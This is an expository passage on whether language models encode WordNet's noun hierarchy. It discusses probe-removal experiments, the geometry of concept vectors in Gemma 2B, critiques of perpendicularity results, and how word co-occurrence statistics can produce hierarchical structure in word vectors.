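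Even a perfect result on these trees would be little evidence that the model organises its nouns as a tree. The trees had at most seven nodes, with numbers shuffled for each problem, so the model had to work out the structure from the prompt rather than from anything it had learned about the numbers. The task also required the path itself. But the model would have to learn WordNet's links in training, and predicting the next word rarely requires counting the links between *poodle* and *violin*.

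### A direct test for the WordNet probe

A direct test would start from the 200-dimensional probe B that Orhan and colleagues fitted to Llama 2. To remove its subspace, one changes each noun's hidden state h to

h − B⁺B(h − μ)

Here μ is the average hidden state of all the nouns, and B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of B, which converts a change in probe coordinates into the smallest hidden-state change that produces it. Afterwards every noun has the same probe coordinates, so all probe distances are zero.

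Subtracting μ is important because it keeps the change to each hidden state small. If nouns' values along some direction range from 50 to 52, setting them all to zero changes each by at least 50, and the model may fail just because it has never processed such a hidden state. Setting them all to the average of 51 changes each by at most 1. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) used centred removal to test whether models depend on a direction that represents the language of a text, while Dawes and colleagues set their directions to zero.

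The next step is to fit a new probe to the changed hidden states. If it still gets a correlation of 0.3 on test nouns, much of the hierarchy is also present in other directions, and a model that still performs well after the removal may be using those. Repeating the removal would only partly solve this problem, as the 738 directions removed from BERT show.

The edit should probably cover all layers, with a probe fitted at each. In Llama 3.1 8B, Sakata and colleagues succeeded 56% of the time when they edited every layer, 40% when they edited only layers 1 to 10, and 4% when they edited only layers 12 to 21. By layer 12, the model had probably already copied what it needed from the noun to later tokens. Since Orhan and colleagues probed nouns on their own, one should also check that the probes still work on nouns inside the test's prompts.

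The simplest way to measure the effect of removing a subspace is to have the model complete sentences such as "A poodle is a kind of", using only test nouns that it gets right before the removal. The experiment would compare the probability of *dog* with that of a close alternative, such as *cat*, and the probability of *animal* with that of *plant*. Because the distance probe mostly captures large categories, removing its subspace should affect the choice between *animal* and *plant* more. The test also needs tasks that depend on the noun but not on its hypernyms, such as giving its plural or completing "She put the poodle on a". If the model can no longer produce *leash*, the subspace contains parts of the word's meaning other than its place in the hierarchy.

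Removal can show only that something in the subspace matters. For this reason, *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) changed grammatical information in hidden states to a different value instead of just erasing it. For WordNet, one could move *poodle* towards the cats by changing h to

h + tB⁺(m_cat − m_dog)

where m_cat and m_dog are the average probe coordinates of the two categories in the training set. At t = 1 the noun moves by the full difference between them, and at t = 0.5 by half. As t rises, *cat* should gradually gain on *dog*, while *animal* should remain likely and *plant* should not gain. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, showed that graded edits like this can work. They changed how strongly a verb favours one sentence structure over another, and the model's preferences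 shifted accordingly.

**What to compare it with.** At least four comparisons seem necessary:

- A random subspace, with each noun's hidden state moved by the same length. Matching only the number of dimensions isn't enough, because 200 random directions out of 5,120 contain about 4% of the variation on average and the probe's may contain much more.
- Random directions chosen from among the strongest directions of variation in the nouns, to avoid the gap in the experiment on small trees.
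- The same probe fitted to a shuffled hierarchy, as in the control for selectivity.
- An intervention that should succeed, such as parent directions from Sakata and colleagues' method or a subspace trained to change the answer.

The last comparison matters most if the probe's subspace has no effect. If the trained subspace changes *dog* to *cat* and the probe's subspace has no more effect than the shuffled one, then the distances behind the score of 0.4 are probably a by-product that Llama 2 doesn't use for this task. If neither the trained subspace nor the probe's has any effect, the test has failed and gives no evidence about the hierarchy.

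## How word co-occurrence can produce the hierarchy

If a language model's hidden states contain part of the noun hierarchy, it must come from the task of predicting text or from the text itself. One account, based on the task, is that a model needs vectors with a particular geometry to replace *bird* with *fish* and still be writing about an animal. Another starts from the text, where nouns that are close in WordNet tend to appear near each other. Compressing these co-occurrence patterns into vectors separates the broad branches of the hierarchy most strongly. The second account explains much of the evidence for the first, but it doesn't yet cover the hidden states that structural probes measure.

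### A parent plus a perpendicular part

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, developed the first account for the last step of a language model, where the model scores every token as a possible next output. Each token has an unembedding vector, and its score is the dot product of that vector with the final hidden state. Adding a vector v to the hidden state therefore changes the log odds between two tokens by

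v · (u₁ − u₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are their unembedding vectors. The change is the same in every sentence.

Adding a vector for the concept *animal* should make animal words more likely than other words, but it shouldn't favour *robin* over *trout*. If it did, it would be a vector for some mixture of *animal* and *bird*. So *robin* and *trout* must have the same dot product with the animal vector, and so must every other animal word. From requirements like this, Park and colleagues prove that

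v_animal · (v_bird − v_animal) = 0

The vector for *bird* is the vector for *animal* plus a vector perpendicular to it. For example, *animal* could be (2, 0, 0), *bird* (2, 1, 0) and *fish* (2, 0, 1). Moving from *bird* to *fish* changes the last two coordinates, while the first, which represents being an animal, stays at 2.

This is close to the structure a distance probe tests for. If all the added parts had length 1 and were perpendicular to each other, the squared distance between two concepts would equal their path distance, as in the exact tree embedding of Coenen and colleagues. But v_bird is a concept vector estimated from all the words in the category, not the vector of the word *bird*, and a probe has to place individual nouns.

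The proof also only describes what perfect concept vectors would look like if a model had them. To find out whether a real model comes close, Park and colleagues estimated vectors for 593 WordNet noun synsets from Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors, using 70% of the words in each category and holding out the rest. The held-out words mostly had the predicted dot product with their category's vector, and random words had a dot product near zero. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out words also had dot products near zero.

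They then added the direction from one category to another and calculated how the log odds changed, both for words from those two categories and for words from two subcategories that should be unaffected:

| Direction added | Change between the two categories | Change between two subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile: −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food: 0.38 ± 1.54 |
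| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player: −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170. The average effect on the odds of a mammal word over a reptile word is close to zero, as the theory predicts. But the standard deviation is 1.22, so the odds for an individual pair typically change by a factor of about three in either direction, and the prediction fails for many words.

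The large effects in the middle column are less impressive than they look, because the averages include words that the researchers used to estimate the directions, and in 2,048 dimensions it is easy to find a direction that separates two short lists of words. The calculation also uses only the unembedding vectors, so it shows how the output layer would respond to such a change, whereas Sakata and colleagues edited hidden states inside a running model.

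### Nonsense categories and the same geometry

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applied Park and colleagues' code to emotion words and to five nonsense categories, one of which contained *toaster*, *penguin*, *jelly*, *cactus* and *submarine*. The plots looked much like those for animals. The nonsense words came from ChatGPT, and a reader who instead drew random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary got a similar but less clear pattern. A longer post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found the same geometry in random unembedding vectors that came from no trained model.

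The longer post attributes this to high dimension and a step called whitening. Before measuring angles, Park and colleagues rescale the space so that the vocabulary's vectors vary equally in every direction. This pushes the vectors of different words towards being perpendicular. Even without whitening, random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with cosines of around 0.02.

Perpendicular words make any invented hierarchy pass the test. Suppose that *toaster* is (1, 0, 0), *penguin* is (0, 1, 0) and *jelly* is (0, 0, 1), and that the vector for a category is the average of its words. The category of all three is then (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Subtracting it from *toaster* gives (⅔, −⅓, −⅓), which is exactly perpendicular to it. (The post's own example adds the words' vectors instead of averaging them, and then this relation fails, but the argument works with averages.)

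Kiho Park replied to the critics in a comment that the plot of joy and sadness had not used an estimated vector for joy. When both vectors were estimated from the critics' word lists, the sadness vector was far from perpendicular to the difference between the two, with a cosine of 0.68. Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and pointed to a revised version of the paper that added two.

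One baseline replaces each parent with a random concept, which moves the cosine far from zero. Park takes this as evidence that high dimension alone can't explain the result, but the cosine would move this way even if all concept vectors were perpendicular. For a parent at (1, 0) and an unrelated child at (0, 1), the child minus the parent is (−1, 1). Its cosine with the parent is −0.71 because the difference includes the parent's vector. The baseline shows that true parents and children overlap, and they overlap partly because every bird word is also an animal word.

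The other baseline, which shuffles the unembedding vectors among the words, is much better. At first the shuffled vectors also came out perpendicular, for the reason shown in the toaster example. The researchers then estimated each concept from its own random 70% of words, so the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's. If the category's sample leaves out *toaster*, its average becomes (0, ½, ½), and the dot product of that average with *toaster* minus the average is −½ instead of 0. With 100 words in the parent and 50 in the child, perpendicular word vectors would give a cosine of about −0.24. The shuffled vectors did give clearly negative values (Park and colleagues mention −0.2), while the original vectors stayed near zero.

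This is good evidence that meaning matters. An animal word's representation resembles those of other animal words, so leaving the word out of the sample hardly changes the estimate. But this resemblance may be enough to produce the result, and it also appears in much simpler models that learn only from how often words appear together.

### From counts to branches

Nava and Wyart show how such counts can produce a tree. They went through English Wikipedia and counted how often two nouns occur within 16 words of each other, giving more weight to closer pairs. If P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j together, and P_i and P_j are the words' overall probabilities, their measure is

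M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

It is 0 if the two words occur together as often as chance predicts, 1 if they occur together three times as often as that, and −2 if they never do. For small departures from chance, it nearly equals the logarithm of P_ij/(P_i P_j), which many older studies of word vectors use.

On average, M falls with WordNet distance d in a roughly exponential way. The curve they fitted is

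M ≈ 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

so each additional link cuts the average by about 70%. At one link, the curve corresponds to words occurring together 1.8 times as often as chance predicts. At two links it is 1.2 times, and at four links only about 1.01 times. The decline isn't just a matter of close pairs sharing a more specific hypernym, since it also appears among pairs whose closest shared hypernym has the same depth.

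Word2vec turns these counts into vectors. To a good approximation, the dot product of two words' vectors equals their entry in M. The vectors have too few dimensions to match every entry, so they capture only the strongest patterns in the table. These patterns are eigenvectors of M. Each assigns one number to every word, and multiplying it by M only rescales it, by a factor called the eigenvalue. The larger the eigenvalue, the more the words' vectors spread out in the corresponding direction.

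Nava and Wyart illustrate this with a small tree of organisms, which divides into plants and animals. Plants divide into flowers and trees, and animals into birds and fish. Taking just the last four words, the fitted curve gives this table:

| | flower | tree | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **flower** | 1.97 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **tree** | 0.17 | 1.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **bird** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.97 | 0.17 |
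| **fish** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 1.97 |

The pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) separates plants from animals. Multiplying the first row by it gives 1.97 + 0.17 − 0.01 − 0.01 = 2.12, and each other row gives the same number with the sign of its entry in the pattern. The pattern is therefore an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue is about 2.1. The pattern (0, 0, 1, −1), which separates birds from fish, has an eigenvalue of 1.97 − 0.17, or 1.8. The broad split has the larger eigenvalue because *flower* and *tree* are on the same side of it, so their similarity is added, while *bird* and *fish* are on opposite sides of the narrow split, so theirs is subtracted.

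Adding the words *plant*, *animal* and *organism* widens the gap. The pattern separating plants from animals has a strength of 2.7, while the one separating birds from fish is still at 1.8, as is the one separating flowers from trees. The strongest pattern, at 3.5, gives every word the same sign and varies only with depth, so it does not distinguish between branches.

Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds for any tree in which every node above the bottom level has the same number of children, as long as M depends only on distance and falls as distance grows. Under these conditions, the strongest pattern for a broad split is never weaker than the strongest pattern for a split further down. WordNet is far less regular, and individual pairs of words depart a lot from the average curve. The researchers treat both as disturbances that blur the predicted patterns without necessarily destroying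 them.

### Tests on word vectors and Gemma 2B

To test how much of the pattern holds in practice, Nava and Wyart sampled small trees of 15 nouns from WordNet, with one noun at the top, two below it, then four, then eight. They sampled up to 5,000 trees for each starting noun. For each tree, they compared the eigenvectors predicted by the fitted curve with those of the actual word vectors.

They compared groups of eigenvectors because splits at the same level have equal eigenvalues, so any combination of those splits is also an eigenvector. In the organism tree, for example, the split between birds and fish can combine with the split between flowers and trees. The score is the share of overlap between the spaces spanned by the k strongest predicted eigenvectors and the k strongest real ones. A perfect match scores 1, and a random space would score k/15 on average, or 0.27 for the top four.

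Word2vec vectors and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors both scored well above the same vectors with shuffled labels. This held for trees of organisms, trees of words about cognition, and trees from the other starting nouns. The critics' main objection to the earlier result was its use of whitening, but the conclusions were similar without it.

The Gemma test deserves more weight than the word2vec test. Nava and Wyart computed their word2vec vectors directly from M, so those vectors had to reflect the counts, and the test mainly shows that real counts are regular enough for the theory to work. Gemma's unembedding vectors have a similar arrangement, which was not guaranteed because Gemma learned by predicting the next token from everything before it.

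The choice of words in both tests also favours the theory. Each noun had to be a single Gemma token with one clear sense, and each sampled noun above the bottom level had exactly two children in the tree. A noun with 18 direct hyponyms in WordNet therefore appears with only two of them at a time. This makes the trees regular, but the tests show little about how well the vectors separate all 18.

Nava and Wyart also repeated Park and colleagues' perpendicularity test. They built artificial word vectors whose dot products follow the fitted curve, with no language model involved, and estimated concept vectors from separate 70% samples. The difference between child and parent was nearly perpendicular to the parent, much as it was for Gemma. It wasn't exactly perpendicular, even without noise in the counts.

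So a similarity that fades with distance in the tree is enough to produce the pattern. The pattern doesn't require a separate mechanism that keeps *animal* fixed while changing *bird* to *fish*. However, the artificial vectors were built from WordNet's own tree, and text influenced them only through the fitted curve's two parameters. The comparison also used random parents as its baseline, the weaker of the two controls. Running the test on vectors made from the raw Wikipedia counts, with shuffled vectors as the baseline, would tie the result more closely to text.

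### What follows for a distance probe

The theory gives a second reason, besides the bias in the loss function, why a 2-D probe keeps large categories and loses small ones. If hidden states resemble word2vec vectors, nouns differ most along the broad distinctions. A fitted probe can amplify the weaker directions that carry fine distinctions, but it also amplifies the noise in them, so fine distinctions should be harder to recover for new nouns.

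The exponential curve may also help explain why even a 200-D probe is far from matching WordNet's distances. Most pairs of nouns are many links apart, and beyond four links, average co-occurrence is within about 1% of chance. Direct co-occurrence therefore gives a model almost no information to distinguish nouns 9 links apart from nouns 14 links apart. A model can still learn a broad division by pooling weak evidence from thousands of words, but this wouldn't give it the number of links between two nouns.

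*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pooling in its study of months, years and places. How often two months occur together depends mostly on the time between them, and the theory predicts that their vectors form a circle, as researchers had already found in language models. The circle remained in word vectors of moderate dimension even after Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that named two months. The months' positions don't depend on those sentences because the use of many other words also varies with the season. If nouns behave the same way, words like *vet* and *fur* could place *dog* and *cat* close together even if no text compared them.

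The theory doesn't cover much of what makes language models different from word2vec. It gives each word one vector, so it can't predict how a sentence changes a word's hidden state. Nava and Wyart left ambiguous words out of their tests and list them as future work.

Context also affects words with a single sense. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) compared hidden states for about a thousand words in a neutral prompt and in prompts that emphasized, for example, the word's category or the feelings it evokes. The words didn't all shift in the same direction, and abstract words varied more than concrete ones. The strongest common direction explained only 7 to 15% of the variation in the shifts. Hu and colleagues also report that the arrangement of concepts shared by different models can't be reduced to co-occurrence statistics.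 This finding is about similarity between models, not WordNet's tree, but it is a reason not to assume that hidden states are just word2vec vectors in a larger space.

Most of this evidence comes from unembedding vectors, which the model uses to produce its output. Structural probes use the hidden states of a noun the model is reading, and the two may differ in geometry. Park and colleagues call the geometry of internal layers an open question because their whitening method works only at the final layer. Nava and Wyart extended their checks to middle-layer hidden states of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, with each noun alone as the prompt, but they have no theory of how a transformer's layers come to have this structure. Without the static-embedding control, it is also unclear how much of Llama 2's score could come from co-occurrence.

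### Broad categories first, in strength or in time

In 2019, Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli showed mathematically that deep linear networks learn broad classes before narrow ones during training. These are simplified neural networks whose layers compute only weighted sums. Such a network should separate plants from animals before it separates birds from fish.

Orhan and colleagues looked for this order in transformers and did not find it. They repeated their nearest-neighbour test on copies of a model saved during training and estimated when each category emerged. The size of a category did not predict when it emerged. For example, the main groups of mammals, such as primates, rodents and carnivores, did not separate from each other before dogs separated from cats within the carnivores.

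This tests a different claim from Nava and Wyart's, so it isn't evidence against their theory. Their theory describes how strong each distinction is in the finished vectors, while Saxe and colleagues' theory describes when a network learns it. Suppose the split between plants and animals ends with a strength of 2.7 and the split between birds and fish with 1.8. If both reach half their final strength after 10,000 training steps, the broad split is stronger at every point, yet neither emerges first. The narrow split could even emerge earlier, for example because its words are more common, and still end up weaker.

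The two orders coincide in deep linear networks because these networks learn stronger patterns in the data faster. Transformers are not linear, and the usual training methods rescale the updates to each parameter, which could weaken the link between a pattern's strength and how fast it is learned. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn pairwise statistics before more complicated ones. This makes it plausible that co-occurrence shapes the vectors early in training, but it doesn't show in what order models learn the distinctions within those statistics.

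The negative result is also fairly weak. The only model that Orhan and colleagues name for this test is a version of Wav2vec 2.0, whose semantic score was about 0.1 and came mostly from the sound of the words. Because this model barely learns the hierarchy, it is poor evidence for the order in which the levels are learned. The nearest-neighbour measure is also a problem, because once dogs cluster with other dogs, the scores for carnivores, mammals and animals rise too.

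A better test would follow the splits directly across Pythia's training checkpoints. For each split, one could measure the distance between the average positions of its two sides, using nouns held out of fitting, and record when this distance reaches half its final value. Measuring progress relative to the final value removes the advantage that strong splits would otherwise have. If broad splits still came first, the theory of deep linear networks would apply to transformers better than the present evidence suggests.

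### Is a statistical hierarchy a real one?

Nava and Wyart conclude that the organisation of word vectors "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Their results support a weaker claim, that co-occurrence is sufficient to produce much of the organisation. Gemma learned its vectors because they helped it predict words, and words that occur together help predict each other. In that sense, co-occurrence statistics influence the vectors through their function. The results do undermine the idea that near-perpendicular parts are a sign of special machinery for handling kinds.

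The hierarchical arrangement can be real even if it comes from word co-occurrence. Similarly, a rough map of a country drawn from a table of train times would be useful even though nobody measured any coordinates. The arrangement's origin also doesn't determine whether a model uses it. Sakata and colleagues changed a model's answers by editing hidden states along parent directions, which is evidence of use wherever the directions came from.

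Co-occurrence is symmetric, since *poodle* appears near *dog* exactly as often as *dog* appears near *poodle*. It can therefore place the two words' vectors close together, but it doesn't directly indicate which is a kind of which. It also places words close together when they are related in other ways. *Dog* and *leash* often share a sentence, though one is an animal and the other an artifact. Distance in WordNet explains only the average level of co-occurrence, so vectors built from co-occurrence should contain a hierarchy of kinds mixed with a good deal of information about topics and situations.

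This suggests a test of how far a language model goes beyond the counts. *Cat* and *mongoose* are both four links from *dog*, but people mention dogs and cats together far more often than dogs and mongooses. If a probe on Llama 2 consistently places *cat* much closer to *dog* than *mongoose* is, and does the same for many similarly matched pairs, its distances follow usage more than taxonomy. If the two distances are similar after controlling for word frequency, the model has learned something about kinds that isn't in the counts for those pairs.
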